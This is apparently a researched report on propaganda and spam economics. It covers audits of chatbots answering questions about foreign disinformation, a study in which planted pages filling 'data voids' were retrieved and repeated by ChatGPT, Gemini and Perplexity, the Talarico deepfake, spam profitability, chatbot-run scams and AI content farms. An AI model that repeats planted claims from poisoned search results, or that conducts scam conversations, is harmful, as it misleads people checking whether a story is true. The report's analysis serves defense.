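The most useful test of recent chatbots is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026). Journalists and NewsGuard took 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran and asked one neutral and one leading question about each. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk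 the stories most of the time.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories the network had spread | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, ten of them narrow | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Same | Same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions about the war, from neutral to slanted, in five languages | Citing any source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
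| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 recent false stories | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |

These rates don't show a trend, because each measures something different. NPR's comparison with search engines is more informative than its 25% figure, since many people who don't ask a chatbot will search instead. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is a fair criticism of estimates of how many people see false answers, but it doesn't excuse giving a false answer to someone who asks.

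Other tests from 2026 confirm how much wording matters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that many chatbots answered factual questions about same-day news with 94% to 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell as low as 19% when the questions contained flaws such as false premises. Language may matter too, although ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. A Policy Genome study described by Euronews (2026) found that the language of a question about the war affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), an open model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian falsehoods of the four models tested when the question was in Russian.

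### What a single page can do

A propagandist can wait for a data void to appear or create one. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described five kinds:

- Breaking news. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people published claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information.
- New terms. Someone invents a phrase, publishes pages that use it and encourages people to search for it.
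- Outdated terms. Reputable publishers stop using an expression that people still search for, and others take it over.
- Fragmented concepts. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different sets of pages about one scandal.
- Problematic queries. Few reliable pages answer a question in the words a conspiracy theorist would use, such as whether the Holocaust happened.

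Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, constructed 56 data voids of these kinds, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always with both its content and a link. When a chatbot used or cited the page, it gave a warning only 26.8% of the time. Skeptical wording and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

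Visibility to search engines did affect the success rate, which was 42% for pages on established websites or on new ones that the researchers had submitted to search engines. If the three levels of visibility were tested equally often, the rate was about 8% for new sites that search engines had to find unaided. One page that search engines can find, on a subject reputable outlets don't already cover, is therefore much more useful to an operator than a thousand pages on well-covered subjects.

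The Pravda network's operators don't seem to choose their subjects this way. Alyukov's group notes that they republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the story. Publishing so much increases the chance that an article will match an obscure question, but it is an inefficient way to fill a void. Guerra and colleagues also measured only what happens after someone has a reason to type the invented term. Giving people that reason usually requires an audience.

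### The Talarico video

In October 2026 Storm-1516 reached that audience on X. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account posted a video of a man appearing to accuse James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of assaulting him as a pupil. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that somebody had set up the account in September with a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the real former student denied the allegation and said the videos were fake. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence.

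The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards in September for the midterm elections.

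NewsGuard's question was harder than it looks because someone had made an accusation, in a fake video, and a correct answer had to explain where it came from. A search that morning could find little authoritative material on it, which made this a breaking-news void. The AI Overview also erred by citing pages that didn't mention the matter.

Brandt argues that chatbots made the story seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they could carry it to a much wider audience than a social media post. The first point is plausible, but no figures support the second. Nobody has published how many people asked chatbots about Talarico, and the 850,000 views were all on X. If one view in a hundred led to a question, chatbots would have received 8,500 questions. At the rates Guerra's group measured, about 22% of the answers, or roughly 1,850, would include the planted claim without a warning.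 That is a tiny number compared with the views, but those answers would go to people who were trying to find out whether the story was true.

### Flooding or persuasion

The Pravda network has mostly failed to drown out other sources. It has published millions of articles, but none appeared in the chatbot answers that Alyukov's group collected on well-covered subjects. The network does better on subjects with little other coverage, where a single page can be enough to appear in an answer.

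When a trusted assistant repeats a planted claim, the likely harm is persuasion, but none of these audits measured whether anyone believed a false answer. In experiments, chatbots have changed opinions by arguing at length, and a sentence in a factual reply is a much weaker form of argument. Still, someone who asks whether a story is true may not have made up their mind, so a wrong answer could influence them more than the same claim in a feed would. No experiment has yet compared these effects.

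### Defenses in search and retrieval

AI companies can choose which sources their chatbots use, and Vykopal's results suggest that the choice makes a difference. Of the sources that were rated, 0.7% of Perplexity's were unreliable, compared with 2.3% of GPT-4o's. On claims about the war, GPT-5's share of unreliable sources fell from 3.0% to 0.8% when it used its slower "thinking" mode. Maristany de las Casas proposes a shared list of Russian state-linked sources for companies to block or label.

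Blocklists of web addresses miss copies posted on other sites. ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, and Grok cites individual X posts, including some by RT journalists. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* found links to the network on Wikipedia, a site that no company would block. Publishing more copies also makes it more likely that one gets past a blocklist. Decode39 describes a false claim about Ukrainians drowning at the Hungarian border that appeared on 11 Pravda sites. If a blocklist covered 95% of the network and missed the rest at random, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 copies got through.

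Chatbots could instead treat near-identical articles as one source, and use a Pravda page only to show where a claim came from, never as evidence that it is true. They could then still cite the network when debunking its claims.

Developers can filter propaganda pages out of the training data before they train a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions. Filtering works against a known set of websites, but it would be much harder with Chinese state media, because its text makes up so much of what is available about the country's leaders.

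If chatbots had refused to answer when evidence was thin, they would not have given the Talarico answers. This rule would also block true stories that only one small newspaper has reported so far, because a search tool finds similarly thin evidence for both. Microsoft adopted a narrow version of the rule after NPR's test. The questions that had produced false summaries no longer produce any, but this fixes only the questions a journalist happened to report.

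A prominent warning at the start of the answer is a better default. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who led the DCWeekly study, told NPR that a caveat buried under repeated disinformation may not do much good. On the morning after the Talarico video, a good answer would have opened with a warning that the accusation came from one video on X and that no reliable source had confirmed it.

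Publishing reliable material fills the void. According to Wack's research, AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, and fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. Chatbots can also bring a fact-check to people who don't read the language it was written in. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot found the debunking and summarized it in its answer.

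One good fact-checking page on each false claim would give chatbots something to cite, however many copies the network's operators publish. NewsGuard identified at least 207 false claims in the network's output, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Writing a page on each is manageable for claims that circulate for months, but it can't help in the first hours after a video like the one about Talarico, when only the chatbot's own caution protects the person asking.

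## Email spam: what it earned, what it cost and what reduced it

The Pravda network can go on publishing for as long as its sponsor pays, even if hardly anyone reads it. Most email spammers live on what they sell, so a researcher who can count their sales can work out whether the spam was worth sending. A spammer's profit per message is

profit = *p* × *v* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a message leads to a sale, *v* is what the spammer earns from the sale and *c* is the cost of sending the message. Sending pays whenever *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, however tiny both are. Filters lower *p*, cutting off payments lowers *v*, and charging senders raises *c*.

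### 350 million messages and 28 sales

For years nobody outside the business knew *p*. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues thought the best way to measure spam was to act as spammers, so in *Spamalytics* (2008) they measured *p* by getting inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely).

Storm's master servers sent message templates and address lists to intermediate computers, called proxies, which passed them to the computers that sent the mail. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and rewrote the web links in the instructions passing through them. People who clicked on these links reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site, which returned an error message at checkout. The researchers counted every attempt to check out as a sale, though they could not tell whether the person would have paid.

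| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the receiving mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders, all but one for male-enhancement products, came to $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $7.86 per million messages. Spammers who advertise for an online pharmacy usually keep 40% to 50% of each sale, so a sending fee of about $4 per million would have wiped out the profit. Hiring a botnet reportedly cost a little under $80 per million at the time. At that price the campaign would have cost about $27,800 and earned the spammer less than $1,400.

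Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues concluded that its operators were probably selling the pills themselves, using stolen machines that cost them almost nothing per message. Their evidence was that the pharmacy campaign went to nearly the same mix of email providers as the messages that spread Storm itself, which only its owners would have sent. If so, the main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers' proxies handled about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have taken in $7,000 a day, or roughly $3.5 million a year if it ran all year. That is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security expert at IBM had said Storm was making.

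With only 28 sales, chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40 instead, which would put revenue between about $5 and $11 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues also warned other researchers not to apply their rates to other campaigns. But even the upper figure is far below the price of renting a botnet, so the finding that this spam could not have covered that price is fairly secure.

People were much more willing to accept something free. Another Storm campaign offered an electronic postcard that was really a program that infected the recipient's computer. One recipient in 265,000 ran the researchers' harmless substitute, nearly 50 times the rate at which people tried to buy pills. Kanich and colleagues estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines to the botnet every day.

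### Who bears the cost

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. That is about $100 lost for every dollar earned, and the true ratio is probably higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States. Their cost estimate is well below the $50 billion that others often cited, and they note that the cost would be much higher if companies had not invested in filtering.

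If the average order was about $100, as in the Storm study, $200 million amounts to two million orders a year, and spam cost Americans about $10,000 for each one. Spam is an extreme case of the imbalance Herbert Simon described, in which most of the burden of information falls on recipients. More than 12 million messages failed to persuade for each one that succeeded. Almost all of the damage came from flooding, through the work of removing spam and the loss of wanted mail.

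### What filters achieved

Mail providers block spam mainly by refusing mail from addresses that have recently sent it and by examining the content of the messages they accept. In the Storm study, receiving servers never accepted about three-quarters of the pharmacy messages, because the address was invalid or the server refused the sender. The researchers measured how many messages got past the filters by adding test accounts to Storm's address lists. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail, while a commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760.

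Blocklists also worked quickly. Of the infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

Many small mail domains seemed to have no effective defenses against spam. Because sending costs almost nothing, a spammer can write to everybody and profit from the unprotected users. Users in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded at the highest rates, and users in the United States, the main target, at the lowest. Countries with high response rates to pharmacy spam usually had high response rates to the fake postcards too. Kanich and colleagues therefore thought the differences came more from the quality of filtering and users' experience with spam than from national interest in the products.

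Filters could hurt the spam business without stopping every message, as long as they made spam more expensive than other kinds of advertising. *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013) reports an estimate by the security company Kaspersky that, by 2013, a click on a link in spam cost about $4.45 and a click on a Facebook advert about 10 cents. The Storm figures are similar in scale. At $80 per million messages, each visit to the pharmacy would have cost $2.64 and brought in 26 cents. Visitors who cost 10 cents each would have brought in more than they cost, provided that people who came from adverts bought as often.

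Kaspersky had a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells protection against spam, but it reported seeing some online shops, such as sellers of fake luxury goods, switch from spam to Facebook adverts. So part of the decline in spam was a move to another channel, where the platform could at least see who was paying.

### Three banks

Spammers could replace most of what they needed within hours. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for what spammers could not replace so quickly. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and picked out those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They found just 45 sales operations behind 69,002 web domains. Most were affiliate programs, which run the shops and pay independent spammers a commission.

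A single sale could involve many parties. On 27 October, for example, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. A Russian company had registered the link's domain nine days earlier. A computer in China directed the browser to the shop, which ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

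The researchers tried to buy from each major program to see who handled the money. They used a new prepaid Visa card for each order, and their card company gave them records identifying the seller's bank. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorized, and 13 banks handled those 76. The researchers then weighted each bank by how much spam advertised the shops it served.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
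|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| A web server | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% | $5 to $200 per thousand hijacked computers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Several days to weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

The researchers bought herbal and over-the-counter remedies but no prescription drugs, and they left out pornography and gambling. They also assumed that every shop in a program used the same bank, which their purchases supported with two small exceptions. None of these limits seems likely to overturn the 95% figure.

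"Click Trajectories" (2011) proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers, for the types of goods that the spam advertised. Each payment carries a code that identifies the type of business, and most of the shops reported theirs correctly, probably because Visa imposes large fines for false codes. The list of banks could be updated with a few undercover purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. Pressuring the foreign banks directly would be slower, and the sales may have been legal where those banks operated. The United States had already used the same approach against online gambling. It would be harder to justify for herbal products, which are largely unregulated, and it could block honest shops that used the same bank.

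Over the next four months, Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders and found that many programs had switched banks, nearly always to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, also in Azerbaijan, and three of the largest pharmacy programs moved to it at around the same time. This supports the idea that few banks would take this business, but it also shows that a list would need constant updating.

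Trademark owners and card networks then made similar efforts in practice to cut off sellers of counterfeit medicines and software. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) combined test purchases with these efforts and followed the sellers' banking relationships for two years. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments to spam-advertised pharmacies and software shops among the successes of the academics it worked with. However, Google supported this kind of research, and it gave no figure for how much spam fell as a result.

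Payment is a bottleneck only for spam that ends in a card purchase. In "stock spam", the sender buys shares in an obscure company, emails millions of people to recommend it and sells when the price rises. The victims buy the shares through their own brokers, so the spammer doesn't need a merchant account.

### Charging senders

Charging senders for each email could make spam unprofitable. A charge of one cent would have been more than 1,200 times what Storm earned per message. But Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work* that it would cost email users $91 billion a year. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had suggested using computing time instead of money, an approach known as proof of work. The sender's computer solves a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer checks the answer. Someone who writes thirty emails a day would not notice the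 delay, but a spammer would not have enough computers to solve all the puzzles.

Laurie and Clayton objected that botnets undermine the idea of requiring computing work for each message, because spammers use other people's computers. In the Storm study, the botnet used 31,348 infected computers to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages. If each message had needed ten seconds of computing, the campaign would have needed about 40,000 days of work. That is about 31 hours per computer, or a little over an hour a day over the campaign.

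The puzzle would have had to take more than three minutes per message to use up all the computing time of those machines over the 26 days. A school or shop that sends 10,000 legitimate emails a day would then need about 23 computers running around the clock. Infected computers are often switched off, so an easier puzzle might be enough, but Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders.

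Adam Back, who had read a draft, replied that their calculations left out a system that requires proof of work only from senders who are new to the recipient. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie accepted that this might change the result, but said it would add complications. One complication is that Storm collected email addresses from the hard drives of the computers it infected, so it could have emailed the owners' friends from machines those friends had already approved.

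A deposit avoids some of these problems. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers put up a small sum with each email, which the recipient could keep if the message wasted their time. Senders who expect their email to be welcome would risk very little. With a one-cent deposit, a spammer would lose about 0.01 cents per message if only one recipient in a hundred claimed the money, which is about 13 times what Storm's messages earned. Botnets could pay deposits with their victims' money, but people are more likely to notice missing money than a busy processor. The larger obstacle is that every mail provider would have to join a common payment system. Fees are easier to introduce where one organization controls the inbox, as a journal or a public agency does.

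Companies can also raise a spammer's costs without charging honest users. Google studied how dealers register accounts in bulk and made its accounts 30% to 40% more expensive on the black market. At the Storm rate of return, an account that costs ten cents would have to send about 12,700 messages to earn that back. A 40% increase, to fourteen cents, would raise the number to about 17,800. A provider that closes accounts well before they send that many messages makes this kind of spam unprofitable. This looks like a better way to raise *c* than a universal fee.

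### Where AI lowers the cost

Bulk spammers had little use for cheaper writing. In 2008 Storm already filled templates with words from lists to make each recipient's message unique and get past filters that look for repeated text. The lowest price Musser found for a short machine-written post in 2023 was $0.0006. At that price, writing a separate message for each of Storm's 347.6 million targets would have cost about $209,000. At a thirtieth of that price, it would still have cost about $7,000, more than twice the campaign's revenue. A spammer would do better to generate a few thousand versions and reuse them.

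Fluent messages could still raise *p* by getting past filters or fooling readers who look for bad grammar. But a spammer paying $80 per million messages would have needed a response rate ten times as high as Storm's just to cover the sending fee, and about twenty times as high after the shop took its half. Better writing also doesn't help a message get past filters that block the sender's address or the site behind the link.

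Scams that depend on conversation are different because their largest cost is dealing with the people who answer the first email, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains. Some write back for weeks, realize what is happening and never pay. Cormac Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) uses this to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell a story that most people have already heard jokes about. A ridiculous story "repels all but the most gullible", so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay.

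Herley compares the scammer to someone running a medical test, who wants to find the true cases without wasting effort on false ones. Answering a reply is worthwhile when

*d* × *G* > *C*,

where *d* is the share of people replying who will eventually pay, *G* is what they pay and *C* is the cost of handling one reply. The rarer the potential victims are, the smaller the fraction of them that a scammer can profitably attack.

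A chatbot lowers *C*, as in the automated romance scams that Kelley and colleagues describe. The table illustrates how much this could matter, using mostly invented figures. It assumes that a scammer sends the same number of emails with either story and that each victim pays $1,000. It also assumes that handling a reply costs $20 if a person does it, or 50 cents if a chatbot does it in ten conversations, at Chen and colleagues' cost per conversation.

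| | Ridiculous story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 30 |
| Profit when a person answers | $8,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit when a chatbot answers | $9,950 | $29,000 |

The ridiculous story is the better choice for a scammer when people answer the replies, but when a chatbot answers them, the plausible story earns more and claims three times as many victims. In the formula, the share of people replying who must eventually pay for the scam to be worthwhile falls from 2% to 0.05%. This suggests that AI would affect fraud mainly by making it worthwhile to pursue sensible people who might say yes, and that the familiar signs of a scam would become less common.

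The example assumes that a chatbot gets people to send money as often as a human would. The 2026 donation experiment, in which an AI outperformed professional canvassers, is weak evidence for this, because giving a charity a few pence from a bonus is very different from sending $1,000 to a stranger.

Cheap replies also weaken a defense that follows from Herley's argument, which is to waste scammers' time. In the example, answering 500 fake replies to the ridiculous story would cost a human scammer $10,000, turning the profit into a loss, but would cost the chatbot's owner $250. Banks are in a better position to help because the victim still has to send the money. A bank that holds a large first payment to an unknown recipient for a day gives the customer time to talk to someone else. Scammers can respond by asking for cryptocurrency or gift cards, and those payments may be impossible to stop.

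### Senders who need no sales

A government that floods a channel with posts can afford a per-message fee that would make spam unprofitable. A one-cent fee on the 448 million posts a year that King and colleagues estimated for China's government commenters would come to about $4.5 million, a small sum for a state. The same number of Storm's spam messages would have earned about $3,500. A fee high enough to deter propaganda would therefore deter many ordinary people first.

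Cutting off payments doesn't work against officials who post as part of their jobs, since they have no customers. It might work against the businesses that governments hire. The French advertising agency behind 70 fake newspapers seems to have had paying clients, and Storm-1516's influencers expect to be paid $100. It could also help against the escort and gambling advertisements that buried news of the Chinese protests, if they were commercial. A betting site needs a way to take deposits, and an investigator can find out who processes them by placing a small bet.

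Filters reduce the amount of spam and government-paid posts that reaches readers. A spammer who faces better filters may eventually give up, as some did when Facebook adverts became cheaper, but an official with a quota of posts has no reason to stop. A platform therefore has to keep paying for its filters for as long as the government pays for the posts.

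## AI-written pages and posts made for advertising money

A content farm publishes large amounts of low-cost text and can earn money as soon as somebody opens a page, because advertisers pay for the view. The visitor doesn't have to believe anything, or buy anything as email spam required, and the owner rarely minds which subject attracts them. AI has made these pages very cheap to produce, and search engines now return many of them. There is little evidence so far that they have made readers give up on reliable news.

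### How views turn into money

A page's profit is roughly

profit = views × revenue per view − cost of making the page.

Many sites make money through an advertising network such as Google's AdSense, which places adverts on the site and pays the owner. Others earn a commission when a visitor follows a link and buys something. Facebook, YouTube and X pay some accounts according to how many people watch or respond to their posts. An owner can also sell an account once it has followers, or use it for fraud.

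Human-written articles cost hundreds of dollars each, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite. If adverts bring in half a cent per view, a $200 article needs 40,000 views to cover its cost. An article generated for six cents, the highest price Musser found in 2023, needs 12.

When an article costs a few cents to generate, a site owner can afford to publish on any subject. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 18 sites that shared one AdSense account, each devoted to a narrow subject such as eggs. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts, which would cost about $17,400 to generate at six cents each and $58 million to commission at $200 each.

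Another 32 near-identical sites carried no adverts and instead linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to businesses wanting to rank higher in search results. Some owners also take over abandoned web addresses. HackySackGame.com now offers injury advice, and posts on the weather and tattoos appear at the former address of a nonprofit that studied government.

Sites like these seem to make their money from single visits. Only 3.1% of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan examined had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

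### AI images on Facebook

A new account gets no readers from a feed that shows only followed accounts, but Facebook now fills much of its feed with recommendations, chosen by predicting what each person will respond to. Posts from accounts that people did not follow made up 8% of American feed views in the second quarter of 2021, 24% in the third quarter of 2023 and, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 36.6% in the second quarter of 2026.

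Recommendations make volume useful again, because each post is another chance to be picked up. If one post in a thousand takes off, an account that publishes 50 a day has a 78% chance of at least one success within a month. The political networks with no audience had the same opportunity in principle, but their posts gave strangers little reason to respond.

In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. The images often showed log cabins, children, wood carvings or Jesus, with captions such as "Made it with my own hands." An image of Jesus as a crab, worshiped by other crabs, received 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. A post with a picture of a kitchen had 40 million views and was among the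 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

Spam Pages earned money by putting a link in the first comment under an image, often to a site full of adverts. Some of those sites consisted mainly of articles that also appeared to be AI-written. Scam Pages implied that they sold the cabin or carving in the picture. Accounts that looked fake then offered to sell the product to commenters or asked them for personal information.

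Some operators had also stolen Pages that already had followers. In December 2023, hackers took over the Page of a touring band with about 9,400 followers and renamed it "Life Nature". It gained about 300,000 followers within a week, which suggests that many of the new followers were fake. In all, 46 of the 120 Pages had changed their names, often from names about unrelated subjects. A Page with a large following is also valuable to propagandists, since influence campaigns sometimes buy Pages instead of building them.

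DiResta and Goldstein selected Pages that were already posting AI images in bulk, and found some by searching for recurring captions. Their study therefore shows how the business works but not how often it fails. Many commenters congratulated the invented artists, though some of these commenters may have been fake accounts. Sending people off Facebook may have become harder. In the second quarter of 2026, 98.9% of American feed views were of posts without an outside link, but Meta's figure probably misses links placed in comments.

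### How much of the web AI has written

Most estimates of how much of the web is AI-written start from the Common Crawl archive. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the archive's snapshots between 2019 and 2026. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English pages. Graphite looked only at dated articles, while He and Govindan classified whole websites.

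| Study | What the researchers counted | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | About 24% contain text that AI wrote or edited |
| Same | English-only pages | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages of any length | 10% |
| Same | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
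| He and Govindan, January to July 2026 | Newly archived English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | 21% are mostly AI-written |
| Graphite, first quarter of 2026 | Newly published English articles | 50% are mostly AI-written |

The 10% and 33% figures for English pages don't conflict, because they measure different things. Bestvater and colleagues reported that one detector, Open Pangram, flagged 10% of the pages a web crawler found, including pages with hardly any text. Visokay and colleagues got 33% by combining Open Pangram with a second detector, Binoculars, and adjusting for the errors of both. They also left out pages with little text, which are probably less likely to contain any AI writing, so their figure describes pages that someone might read.

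Much of the AI-written text on the web is not spam. The least-linked sites in Visokay's sample include a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, and a business like these may only have asked a chatbot to tidy up its description. Of the mostly AI-written sites in He and Govindan's study, 79.6% had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites, but many belonged to plumbers, clinics and software companies, and only 16.9% used AdSense. The share of the web written by AI is therefore a poor estimate of the share written by content farms.

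The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay estimates that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new pages stays at half, because older pages disappear. But if nothing else changed, the rise would slow as the share of all pages approached half. It sped up instead, which suggests that AI is spreading in other kinds of page, or that more people are using it to edit what they write.

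### How detectors err

Open Pangram learned from labeled examples to distinguish human text from AI text. Binoculars, which He and Govindan also used, measures how predictable a passage is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Their method classified a site hosting the Bible as AI-written because language models have learned the Bible's text so well that every verse is predictable to them.

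Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their detectors on pages archived before 2022, when almost no AI text existed. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, probably because it was reacting to site templates. They then corrected for both kinds of error. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

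where *f* is the share of human text that the detector flags and *m* is the share of AI text that it misses. With *f* at 28.5%, a detector would appear to find AI text on more than a quarter of bilingual pages even if there were none. Visokay's estimates for other languages are the least certain, because Open Pangram caught only about 36% of the non-English AI text in its test.

Detectors, especially free ones, increasingly miss AI-written text. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 sites with an updated commercial website builder, and their method recognized none of them, nor any of the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The share of mostly AI-written sites in their data fell in the second half of 2025 after years of growth,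 and they suspect that their method was missing text from newer models.

Graphite's plateau is less likely to be an illusion of this kind, because Graphite used three commercial detectors that each missed less than 5% of the articles it generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those articles came from simple prompts, though. When Epoch AI, a research organization, tested detectors on AI passages that imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10.1% and GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed 10.8%.

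### What people are shown

AI text is most common on sites that few people visit, which limits its harm to readers. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many well-linked sites link to. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the least central. PageRank also estimates the share of time a person clicking links at random would spend on each site. Weighting the groups by that time would lower the AI share from 24% to somewhere between 15% and 21%. However, few people browse at random, and search engines have more influence on which pages they see.

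In June 2025 Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. Its *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that 14% of the articles were written mostly by AI, but only 7% of those in first place. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones, so the corrected figures would be about 10% and 3%. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the uncorrected share was 18%. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on getting search traffic, but its figures are a reason not to rely on AI-written articles, one of the cheapest ways to get that traffic.

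Bing was less selective. In 2025, He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions, and for 43.8% of the questions at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly AI-written site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. They made up 13.6% of the sites that He and Govindan could classify, a minimum because of the newer models.

He and Govindan found AI-written pages in search results, but they counted links rather than clicks and did not judge whether the AI pages were less useful. Their study therefore does not show that these pages crowd out better ones. A decisive test would compare how often people found a correct answer with and without these pages in their results.

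There are signs that AI has changed who publishes. He and Govindan looked at 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. In 14% of them, the newer pages looked distinctly more like AI text, about 14 times as many sites as expected by chance. Among sites in Bing's results, those that had become mostly AI-written added new pages at 2.3 times their earlier rate, while the others added them at 0.7 times their earlier rate. The others may have slowed because they lost readers to AI pages, but they could also have lost readers to chatbots or social media. The rates also depend on which pages the Internet Archive saved.

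### Does the flood destroy trust?

A common worry is that people who can't tell real material from fake will stop trusting anything. The best available test is the field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that warned readers trusted news less but visited the paper more. In early 2025, Campante and colleagues gave 17,199 visitors and subscribers one of two picture quizzes. One group had to identify the AI-made image in each of three pairs and got 28% of the answers right. The control group had to say where real photographs were taken and got 88% right.

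The AI quiz made people considerably more worried about misinformation but hardly changed their trust. On a scale up to 3, trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 from 2.9, and trust in X fell by about 0.03 from 0.24. Readers still used the newspaper more, which suggests they had not concluded that nothing was reliable. Campante and colleagues explain this by saying that readers compare sources. If fakes make every source less reliable but a good newspaper can check its pictures, its advantage over the others grows even while trust in it falls slightly.

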